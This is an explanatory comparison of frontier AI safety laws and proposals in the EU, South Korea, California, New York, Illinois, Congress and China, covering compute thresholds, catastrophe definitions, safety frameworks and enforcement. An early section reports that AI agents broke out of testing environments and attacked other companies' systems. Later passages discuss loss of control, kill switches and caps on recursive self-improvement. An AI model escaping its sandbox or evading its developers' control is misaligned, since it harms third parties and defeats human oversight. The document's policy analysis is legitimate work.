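# Frontier AI safety law compared: oversight, technical standards, emergency powers and liability

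## The laws and proposals being compared

Frontier AI safety law consists of statutes and proposed statutes aimed at the most capable AI models and the companies that build them. The European Union adopted the first binding rules for these models in 2024, South Korea's parliament passed an act that December, and California followed in September 2025. New York and Illinois now have their own laws, and the US Congress has a growing number of bills before it. China has binding rules on generative AI services but no general AI law.

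A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. A developer makes one by training a very large neural network on text, code and images, and ends up with a file of numbers, the weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Whoever holds that file, and enough computers, can run the model. Capability is hard to write into a statute, so most of these laws count the arithmetic that went into training instead. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, and the American state laws start at 10^26 of them. (CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, expands FLOPs as operations "per second", but that is a measure of how fast a computer runs. The laws count the total over the whole of training.)

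### Why lawmakers treat these models apart

Product law usually regulates products by their use. A regulator assesses whether a medical device or a hiring tool, for example, is safe for its intended purpose. A frontier model has no single purpose. The same weights can power a homework tutor, a programming assistant and a chemistry helper, and a flaw in the weights affects all three. The firm that built the tutor can fix its own app, but it usually cannot retrain the underlying model. The laws compared here therefore also apply to the model's developer.

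Product law also tends to apply only from the point of sale, which can be too late for frontier models because they can cause harm during testing. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in 2026 AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments, reached the open internet and attacked other companies' systems. A model can also be stolen before it is released. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that had reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. A thief who copied its weights would have bypassed that restriction entirely.

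Car safety rules grew out of crash statistics, but there are no statistics on pandemics engineered with a model's help, and lawmakers who wait for them will act only after such a pandemic has happened. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, relied on early signs instead. TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’* describes one of them, a test on which OpenAI's o3 model reportedly beat 94% of virologists. A test score is weak evidence of what a novice could do in a laboratory, and models have improved a great deal since then. But the argument for acting on early signs depends only on a novice's chance of success not being negligible, because the number of deaths could be very large.

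### The European Union and South Korea

The EU AI Act is binding law in all member states. Most of it classifies AI systems by use. After the release of ChatGPT, its drafters added a chapter on general-purpose models, which places stricter duties on the most capable ones, called "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the duties in that chapter have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

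The Code of Practice accompanies that chapter. Independent experts drafted it at the Commission's invitation, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Companies don't have to sign it, but a provider that follows it can cite it as proof of compliance, while other providers must prove compliance another way. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to the systemic-risk tier and is the part closest to the American laws. CSIS judges that the EU regime covers a wider range of models, risks and harms than any US state law.

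South Korea's AI Basic Act, also binding, took effect on 22 January 2026. It is half industrial policy and half regulation, and its safety duty for models trained with more than a certain amount of compute is one of many provisions. The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces the Act and has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year.

### California, from the veto to the November report

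California's current law is easiest to understand as the successor to SB 1047, a failed bill by state senator Scott Wiener. SB 1047 would have required the largest developers to accept outside safety audits and build in a "kill switch", a means of shutting their models down. It would also have clarified developers' legal liability and put duties on companies that rent out computing power. Critics feared that it would stifle innovation and open-source AI. Both houses passed it despite fierce industry opposition, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. TIME quotes him calling it "well-intentioned" but not the "best approach to protecting the public".

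In his veto message, Newsom also objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, when a small specialised model in a sensitive setting might be just as dangerous. This is a fair objection to any compute threshold, and it also applies to the law he signed a year later, which starts from training compute too.

After the veto, Newsom set up a working group whose three leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had prominently opposed SB 1047. Its June 2025 report favoured transparency and proposed independent testing of models. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires transparency but leaves independent testing optional. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it has been binding since 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework (a written account of how they assess severe risks and what they do about them) and report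 certain incidents to the state. The California Legislature's *SB 53* has the Attorney General enforce the law through civil penalties and the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, receive the incident reports.

Newsom reopened his compromise about a year later, after the agents' attacks. On 18 September 2026, he ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law by 16 November, and several of the ideas he asked them to study came from the bill he had vetoed. He also told them to speed up the implementation of two laws he had recently signed. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors.

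The result is a report titled *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which Newsom released on 18 November 2026. Press accounts tend to credit it to a panel of experts. According to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the California Government Operations Agency developed it, in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside advisers:

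- Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter product leader and the first White House Chief Digital Officer
- Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI alignment and on the design of legal systems for AI
- Alondra Nelson, of the Institute for Advanced Study, a former acting director of the White House science office
- Rob Reich, a Stanford professor and former adviser to the US AI Safety Institute

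They recommend mandatory state standards, compulsory outside checks, and state powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI models design their own successors. None of this is law, though a hurried reader could think otherwise from the line "NEW: Emergency shutdown authority" near the top of the governor's announcement. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays the Turkish agency Anadolu, correctly describes the recommendations as non-binding until the legislature acts. Legislators could propose bills from 7 December, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so any such bill will probably need the signature of his elected successor, Xavier Becerra.

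### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes, which the legislature enacted in 2026. The amended Act is much closer to California's law than the original bill was, so descriptions of RAISE from 2025 are often wrong about the current law. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a legal notice that Mondaq published in April 2026. The state Attorney General can sue for penalties, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers.

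Illinois came next with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. It has the same basic structure as the California and New York laws. The main difference is that Illinois requires large developers to hire outside auditors, while the other two states only ask them to disclose whether they did. Under Illinois's default rule, a bill that passes by the end of May and names no starting date takes effect on the following 1 January.

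Legislators in other states have also proposed frontier AI safety laws. Michigan's H.B. 4668 and Massachusetts's S. 2630 had not passed by the middle of 2026. In Utah, Republican representative Doug Fiefia withdrew his bill earlier that year and plans to reintroduce it.

CSIS concludes from this record that heavy bills fail and that modest ones, which mirror what companies already do, become law. That is right about the past, but it has quickly aged badly as a forecast. The CSIS analysis stops in June 2026 and reports that the kill switch had "lost traction", with no newer state bill containing one. Within five months, kill switches had reappeared in the California recommendations and in more than one federal proposal.

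### Congress and the White House

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, as *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on 2 December 2026. Existing federal measures are mostly voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 set up a framework under which companies may choose to give the government access to their models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body formerly called the US AI Safety Institute, has evaluation agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

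The most important bill for this comparison is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. It began as part of *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft that Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released on 4 June 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains why the draft was split into separate bills. At 269 pages, it would have had to pass through as many as eight House committees. Eleven bills containing most of the draft cleared the House Science Committee in July. The rules for the most powerful models went into the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and Obernolte introduced on 23 July. That bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

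As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create federal oversight of frontier AI and displace much of the state law described above. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. But that version may not go forward. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterms, and on 19 November Trahan published an outline of a rewrite under which stricter state laws would survive. The full text of the rewrite was still unreleased ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

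The FRONTIER Act will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. It would then have to be reintroduced under a new number, and would still need the signature of a president who opposes most AI regulation.

Several other federal proposals, none of them close to passage, come up in later sections. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) surveys the main ones. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to guard against its risks. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical means to shut their systems down. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would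 let people sue over hacking by AI agents.

### China

Chinese regulators already police AI services under binding administrative rules, mainly the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. In June 2025, for example, Shanghai's internet regulator announced penalties against several services and put three companies under investigation for going back online without approval or adequate safeguards. China has no single statute covering all AI, and the government has moved towards one, away from it, and then towards it again.

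The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft AI law in its 2023 and 2024 legislative plans among the items it was preparing to submit to the legislature. The 2025 plan dropped the item and mentioned only advancing "legislation for the sound development of AI". Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reports the view of Zhang Linghan, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law, that the change was strategic and did not reflect a loss of interest. She says other laws have passed after being dropped from annual plans. Geopolitechs agrees that Beijing has not given up on regulation, but thinks a comprehensive law on the European model is unlikely.

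Official statements about an AI law became firmer in 2026. During the legislature's annual session in March, the justice minister, He Rong, said that the government would speed up its study of AI legislation that year. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, went further and promised faster work on a "foundational, comprehensive" AI law, along with safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) ("China to accelerate work on comprehensive AI legislation") reports both remarks. Wang gave no date and her agency does not pass laws, so her statement is better evidence of political will than of a text about to appear. No official draft was public at the time of the report.

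Chinese scholars have published their own drafts of an AI law. A group of legal academics around Zhang released one in March 2024. In October 2026 four bodies, including Zhejiang University's Guanghua Law School and its institute for digital law, issued an "expert proposal" labelled Zhejiang University version 1.0. Scholars interviewed for Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) ("Zhejiang University's proposed AI law is out") said that it protects users' rights and addresses companies' complaints about duplicated compliance and too many procedures before launch. Neither draft has official standing. They show what Chinese specialists think a law should contain, but the eventual law may look quite different.

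### Status at the start of December 2026

| Instrument | Status | Date of effect | Enforcing body |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Binding law | 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary commitment | Published July 2025 | None of its own; the AI Office considers it when checking compliance with the Act |
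| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Binding law | 22 January 2026 | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | None | None |
| California SB 53 | Binding law | 1 January 2026 | Attorney General |
| California recommendations of 18 November 2026 | Proposal | None | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding law, amended 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Attorney General; office in the Department of Financial Services |
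| Illinois SB 315 | Binding law | 1 January 2027, by the state's default rule | Attorney General |
| US FRONTIER Act | Proposal, in House committee | None | Department of Commerce, for emergency orders |
| US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Proposal | None | A new federal agency |
| China, Interim Measures on generative AI | Binding administrative rules | 15 August 2023 | Cyberspace Administration of China and other regulators |
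| China, comprehensive AI law | No official draft public | None | None |
| Chinese drafts of March 2024 and October 2026 | Scholars' drafts | None | None |

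## Which developers and which harms the laws cover

The EU, South Korea and the three American states all use training compute to determine which developers their laws cover, and the American states add a revenue test. The laws differ more on which harms they cover. The American definition of a catastrophe has casualty and dollar thresholds and a closed list of causes, while European and Chinese rules also cover harms that can't be measured in casualties or dollars.

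### The tests for developers

The EU AI Act sets two compute thresholds. CSIS puts the lower one at 10^23 FLOP, and a provider whose model reaches it must produce technical documentation and a copyright policy. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and the provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against attack.

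A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that a planned model will cross it. The provider can contest the presumption of systemic risk by arguing in the notification that its model is an exception and poses no such risk, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. An annex to the Act lists the factors to weigh, including the number of parameters, the quality of the training data, benchmark results and the number of business users in the EU. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes the 10^25 threshold as having exceptions above and below it.

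California's compute threshold has no exceptions. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the enacted text, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many different tasks. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold, so some duties can begin before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. It becomes a *large* frontier developer, with much heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year.

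The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats these definitions almost word for word, but exempts New York's accredited universities when they do academic research. Illinois did much the same as California, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a common state-level model. The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor rescinded. South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the number to a presidential decree, and the government also chose 10^26.

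China's binding Interim Measures apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in China, whatever the model's size or training compute. Services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The Measures do not cover a company that trains a very large model but does not offer it to anyone, whereas California law would already treat that company as a frontier developer.

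The Chinese scholars' draft of March 2024 is broader still. In AGORA's unofficial translation, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), the general duties apply to all AI development, provision and use, and "critical AI" is subject to special supervision. The label resembles "critical information infrastructure", a category in Chinese cybersecurity law that depends on how much damage a failure would do. Under a test of that kind, a small model that runs a power grid could matter more than a much larger one used for low-risk tasks.

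### Two models and a revenue figure

Anyone who knows the size of a language model and of its training data can estimate the compute with a standard formula:

C = 6ND

C is the number of operations in the main training run, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that the model reads. Each parameter takes part in about two operations for every token, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter for each token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and for those models N is the number used.

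Take a model with 400 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

That is more than three times the EU's upper threshold and about a third of the American one. The developer must notify the European Commission but has no obligations under the frontier laws of California, New York or Illinois.

Now take a model with 1 trillion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens:

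6 × (1 × 10^12) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26

This model exceeds every threshold, including South Korea's. If its developer earned $2 billion last year, the full American duties apply. If the developer earned $300 million, it counts as a frontier developer but not a large one. It must still publish a basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to write a safety framework, publish summaries of its risk assessments or send the state regular summaries about internal use.

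CSIS describes SB 53 as covering only developers with more than $500 million in revenue, but the statute also places lighter duties on developers who reach only the compute threshold. Those developers must publish a "high-level transparency report", as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee notes in its analysis. The mistake may not matter much in practice, because California's penalties apply only to large frontier developers. Fine points this out in *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*, and adds that the law does not address enforcement against the rest. The main penalty clauses in New York and Illinois also apply only to large developers.

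The revenue test exists to spare small companies, but a company that can pay for 10^26 operations is hardly small. SB 1047 paired the same compute figure with a training cost of at least $100 million. A start-up with billions from investors and few customers stays in the lighter tier, however capable its model. The test also runs late. If such a company earns its first billion in 2027, it becomes a large frontier developer only in January 2028. (The affiliates clause does close one obvious loophole, since a small lab that belongs to a technology giant counts the giant's revenue as its own.)

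### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

After the main training run, a developer usually fine-tunes the model on narrower data, then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. All three American laws add the computing power used for this later work to that of the original run, including "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies.

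A model can become a frontier model long after its main training run has finished. The 400-billion-parameter model starts 6.4 × 10^25 operations below the American threshold. Suppose its developer then trains it by reinforcement learning on 22 trillion tokens that the model generates. At six operations per parameter per token, the training updates add about 5.3 × 10^25 operations, which brings the total to 8.9 × 10^25, still below the threshold. Generating the tokens takes about two more operations per parameter per token, which adds another 1.8 × 10^25 and brings the total to roughly 1.07 × 10^26, above the threshold.

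Whether this developer has any duties under the American statutes therefore depends on whether generating the tokens counts as computing "for" reinforcement learning. The statutes don't settle this. The natural reading is that it counts, since the model learns from the attempts it generates, but a company just under the threshold would have an incentive to argue otherwise. The EU text leaves less room for that argument. Under a recital to the AI Act, training compute includes the compute used for all activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as generating synthetic training data.

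SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing that "the person has used, or intends to use". Fine argues that a company that fine-tunes someone else's model is very unlikely to qualify, because its own modifications would never come near 10^26 operations. That seems right for California and New York. The same conclusion is likely in Illinois but less certain, because the Illinois wording lacks the phrase about what the person has used.

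This leaves a gap, because someone could download an open-weight frontier model, remove its safeguards with cheap fine-tuning and release the result without becoming a frontier developer. SB 1047 would have narrowed the gap. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* describes the bill's separate test for fine-tuned models, which required compute above a set threshold and a cost above $10 million, but removing safeguards usually costs far less. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 are similarly limited. They generally treat a modifier as a new provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, which is 4 × 10^25 operations for the trillion-parameter model.

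Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, can also produce a capable model with little compute. An earlier version of RAISE covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million, but the final law does not mention them. CSIS thinks New York's legislators probably realized that developers could get the same result with other techniques that the clause didn't cover. But that is a reason to broaden the clause, and the legislature dropped it without adopting a broader one.

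### What counts as a catastrophe in the American states

The three state laws share one definition of catastrophic risk. It requires a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

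- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (the version that one chamber passes to the other) sets the damage threshold at $1 billion, the same as California's. METR's comparison of the signed laws gives the same figure, but some press accounts get it wrong. The text requires both harm on the stated scale and one of the listed causes. A law-firm note on Mondaq wrongly treats the casualty figure, the weapons help and the loss of control as each sufficient on its own.

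An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act set a higher causal standard. Gluck, in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, notes that that version required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and those activities to be a "substantial factor" in it. Under the current wording, a risk can qualify even if the disaster is unlikely. This suits a law about catastrophic risks, because a disaster such as an engineered pandemic would not be a probable consequence of releasing a chatbot.

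Each law also excludes the lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage, so if an AI agent's attack destroys $200 million of equipment and reduces the victim's market value by $5 billion, only the $200 million counts.

The most contestable exclusion covers information that anyone could find in "a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. A capable model is dangerous mostly because it can select the right papers, combine them and explain why an attempt failed. A correct, personalised procedure is not substantially similar to the separate articles that contain its parts. But a developer could argue that its model added nothing, because most of what a would-be poisoner needs is already in print.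 If a court accepted that argument, much of the first item on the list would be excluded.

The requirement that no human be supervising creates a bigger gap. If a criminal directs a model step by step through an attack on a bank, the criminal's oversight takes the attack out of the definition. The legislature's findings in SB 53 name AI-enabled hacking and "malicious uses" among the dangers, yet human-directed hacking does not fit any listed cause unless the model also evades someone's control.

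### Wider harms in Europe and China

The EU defines systemic risks as those that come from the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, have a significant effect on the EU market and can spread at scale. That effect can come from a model's reach, or from foreseeable damage to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of casualties or amount of financial damage.

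A developer would find that hard to apply alone, so the Code of Practice names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The lists overlap for the worst cases, and differ sharply elsewhere:

| Foreseeable event | California, New York, Illinois | EU |
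|---|---|---|
| A model guides an amateur to a nerve agent that kills 60 people | Covered, unless the information was already public in similar form | Covered |
| A hacker directs a model in an attack that destroys $3 billion of property | Probably not covered, because a human was in charge | Covered as cyber offence |
| An unsupervised model tricks two million people out of $600 each | Unclear: $1.2 billion in total, but perhaps not a "single incident" | Probably covered, because the harm spreads at scale |
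| Personalised deception of millions of voters swings an election | Not covered | Covered as harmful manipulation |

The American approach has the advantage of being easier to test against. A developer can test whether a model gives expert-level help with a nerve agent, and outsiders can dispute the result. Harm to "society as a whole" is much harder to test for, and two honest companies could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. But a single-incident rule deals badly with software that can repeat a small harm millions of times. The scam in the table would cost its victims more than many single disasters do.

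Chinese rules also cover political content, which American and European law do not. The Interim Measures forbid generative AI services from producing content that incites subversion of state power, endangers national security or harms national unity and social stability. They also require content to reflect "core socialist values". The scholars' draft is milder in tone, but its safety duties still refer to national security, the public interest and social morality. A Chinese regulator that calls a model unsafe may mean that it helps people make weapons, or that it answers a question about a forbidden political subject. Claims that China and the West agree on AI safety therefore hold for weapons and loss of control, but not for political speech.

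### Is compute a good proxy for danger?

Lawmakers use a threshold of 10^26 training operations in the hope that models above it are, on the whole, more dangerous than models below it, although nothing about a model changes suddenly at that point. Newsom challenged the assumption that models above the threshold are more dangerous when he raised the risks of small, specialised models in his veto.

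Better training methods strengthen his objection because they let developers get the same capability from less compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 3.7 × 10^24 in three, which is below even the EU's upper threshold. A model can also do better on hard problems by reasoning longer about each answer, and that compute isn't counted because it is used after training.

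Specialised models fall outside the laws even when they exceed the compute threshold. A system trained only on protein or virus data is not a foundation model under the state laws, because its training data are not broad and its output is not general. Lowering the threshold to 10^24 would not change that. The EU's chapter has the same limit, since it applies only to general-purpose models.

Compute thresholds can also cover too many models. As chips get cheaper, more companies will train models that exceed any fixed threshold but are nowhere near the frontier. The Mondaq note cites unnamed analysts who project about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

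Nobody knows exactly how many models exceed the compute thresholds, because companies often keep their training compute secret. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates training compute, tracked three models trained with more than 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen with between 10^25 and 10^26. That makes about eighteen above the EU threshold. CSIS infers that the state laws would in practice cover only OpenAI and xAI. That is almost certainly too few, because a public count can miss models and METR lists Google and Anthropic among the developers that the state laws govern.

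The argument for a compute threshold, despite these drawbacks, is that a developer knows roughly how much compute a model will take before training it. The developer needs a fair estimate to reserve chips, plan the data and pay for electricity. Outsiders such as inspectors can also judge whether a company's claim to be under the threshold is plausible if they know the size of the cluster and the dates of the run. For example, a cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of capacity, performs 4 × 10^19 operations a second. It passes 10^25 operations in about three days and 10^26 in about 29.

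A test of dangerous capabilities measures something much closer to what lawmakers care about than compute does, but it can only be run once the model exists, when someone may already have stolen or misused the weights. The result also depends on how hard the testers tried, and a company that wants to stay outside the law has an incentive not to try hard. Under SB 53, future definitions should aim for early determination (before training if possible), simplicity, and verification by people other than the developer. Compute does well on all three, while capability tests do badly on at least the first.

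Compute is a reasonable way to decide which developers must check their models for danger, but it is a poor measure of which models are dangerous. A threshold that covers a harmless model adds some testing and paperwork, which cost the developer little compared with the training run, but one that misses a dangerous model could lead to deaths. A fixed threshold alone cannot correct such an omission, and the laws differ most in what they add to it.

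The EU has the strongest remedy for dangerous small models, because the Commission can designate one directly and can change the threshold without a new Act. South Korea's government can amend its decree. California's bill would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered, but amendments removed that power, according to a California Legislature analysis. Instead, the Department of Technology will recommend changes each year, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. These changes take effect only if the legislature passes them, so the state would be slow to respond if a dangerous small model appeared. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledges that smaller companies' models may come to pose catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

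If a regulator can designate companies below the threshold, those companies can never be sure of staying outside the law, which is a real burden for a start-up. The power still seems justified, provided that the regulator must give reasons and the company can contest them, because without it the regulator could know about a dangerous model and have no authority over it.

Other proposals would rely less on compute. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed citizens' initiative on file with the state's Attorney General, lists company characteristics alongside the 10^26 figure, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending and more than 500 AI staff. These tests would cover a rich laboratory whose best model was trained with less compute, but not a small group working from open weights. The voluntary federal framework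 of June 2026 sets no numerical threshold and, according to Mondaq, lets the director of the National Security Agency choose which models are covered.

Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the baseline standards in California's November recommendations would apply to "all AI companies". The proposed cap on recursive self-improvement would depend on what a developer does with its models, so a developer could trigger it with a model below every compute threshold now in force.

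## Duties from training to release and later changes

The trillion-parameter model from the earlier example exceeds every compute threshold, and its developer earned $2 billion last year. In this scenario, the company starts training in February 2027, lets its own staff use the model from June, opens it to the public in September, gives it new tools in December and withdraws it in 2029. In Europe and the American states, the company's duties begin with the training run. In China, the main check comes shortly before the public launch, but the company needs a regulator's consent, which no enacted law requires in Europe or the United States.

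### Safety frameworks

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice sets out a procedure for meeting the AI Act's short list of duties. A company that signs the code writes a safety and security framework and gives it to the Commission's AI Office. The framework must explain how the company will assess and reduce systemic risks, how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and who in the company is responsible. It must also include an estimate of when the company will build a model more dangerous than any it has now. The company publishes at most a summary, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risk.

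The company must also decide when during development it will run quick tests, many of them automated. It might run them each time the training compute doubles, or before staff first get access. Without these tests, a dangerous skill could go unnoticed for months, until the full assessment.

The American state laws require a document with nearly the same name. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, a large frontier developer must describe its approach to ten matters:

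- incorporating national standards, international standards and industry best practice
- setting and assessing thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
- applying safeguards based on those assessments
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company
- using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
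- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs new disclosures
- protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry all this out
- managing the risks of internal use, including a model that gets around oversight

New York's law covers the same topics but requires more detail. Illinois gives large developers until 1 January 2028 to publish a framework, according to the National Law Review. From 1 January 2027, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement. This is a registration form that lists the company's identity, its premises in the state, some ownership details and a contact for regulators, but need not include anything about the model's dangers.

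CSIS counts the safety framework among four measures that recur in American and foreign laws and form an emerging global baseline. The documents are similar, but the Code requires signatories to be able to show that they followed a sequence of decisions, while SB 53 lists subjects to cover. A developer that wrote two honest but uninformative paragraphs on each subject might well comply with SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53 led by Scott Singer, identifies how detailed the frameworks should be as one of the choices California still has to make.

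South Korea's act is much shorter on this point. The developer of a system above the compute threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the ministry the results.

### How a published promise becomes enforceable

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The duty to comply gives the company's own promises legal force. For example, if its framework promises that outside biologists will test every model before release, the company breaks California law by releasing a model without that test, even though SB 53 doesn't mention biologists. The Attorney General can then seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million. Illinois's law works the same way, according to the National Law Review. Both laws also forbid a company from making materially false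 or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time.

But under SB 53 a company can change its promise without anyone's approval, and it has 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework and a justification. If it drops the biologists' test on 1 September, releases the model on 2 September and publishes the change on 30 September, the Attorney General could argue that the published version still bound the company on the day of release. The 30-day allowance suggests that it did not, in which case the public would learn of the weaker promise four weeks after the release. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes an open letter whose signatories accuse Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". SB 53 would not have stopped a company from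 weakening its pledges openly and with reasons.

The law enforces whatever a company promises, which also gives companies an incentive to promise little. The argument for this arrangement is that companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their own practices, makes them disclose the evidence, and learns enough to write better rules later. Ziosi describes SB 53 in roughly these terms and adds that it should not be the last word. This argument seems right to me only if later rules do arrive, since nothing in the present law pushes companies to make vague frameworks more precise.

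### The Code's steps from risk to decision

Before the September launch, a signatory to the Code must complete a full risk assessment. It first identifies the systemic risks the model could pose, including the four that every signatory must consider, and writes scenarios concrete enough to test. For example, a scenario could describe an amateur who can grow and spread a known virus with the model's help but not without it, whereas "biological weapons" would be too broad.

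The company then analyses each scenario. It gathers evidence that doesn't depend on the model, such as past incidents and expert forecasts, and it tests the model with question sets, simulated attacks, or experiments that compare people who have the model with people who don't. The testers need enough staff, computing power and time, and the Code recommends giving them at least 20 business days. Where security allows, they should also get a version with minimal safeguards, because a model that refuses dangerous questions may still be able to answer them, and a thief who copies the weights can remove the refusals. The company uses the evidence and test results to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.

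The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must have defined measurable risk tiers in advance, based on what the model can do, and must leave a safety margin. Suppose novices using the model complete 40% of the steps in a harmless stand-in for a dangerous procedure, while novices with only a search engine complete 15%. If the company set its limit at 30% and allows ten percentage points for test error, the result with the model must be below 20%. A signatory may proceed with development, release or use only if it judges the risks acceptable, so at 40% the company can't go ahead.

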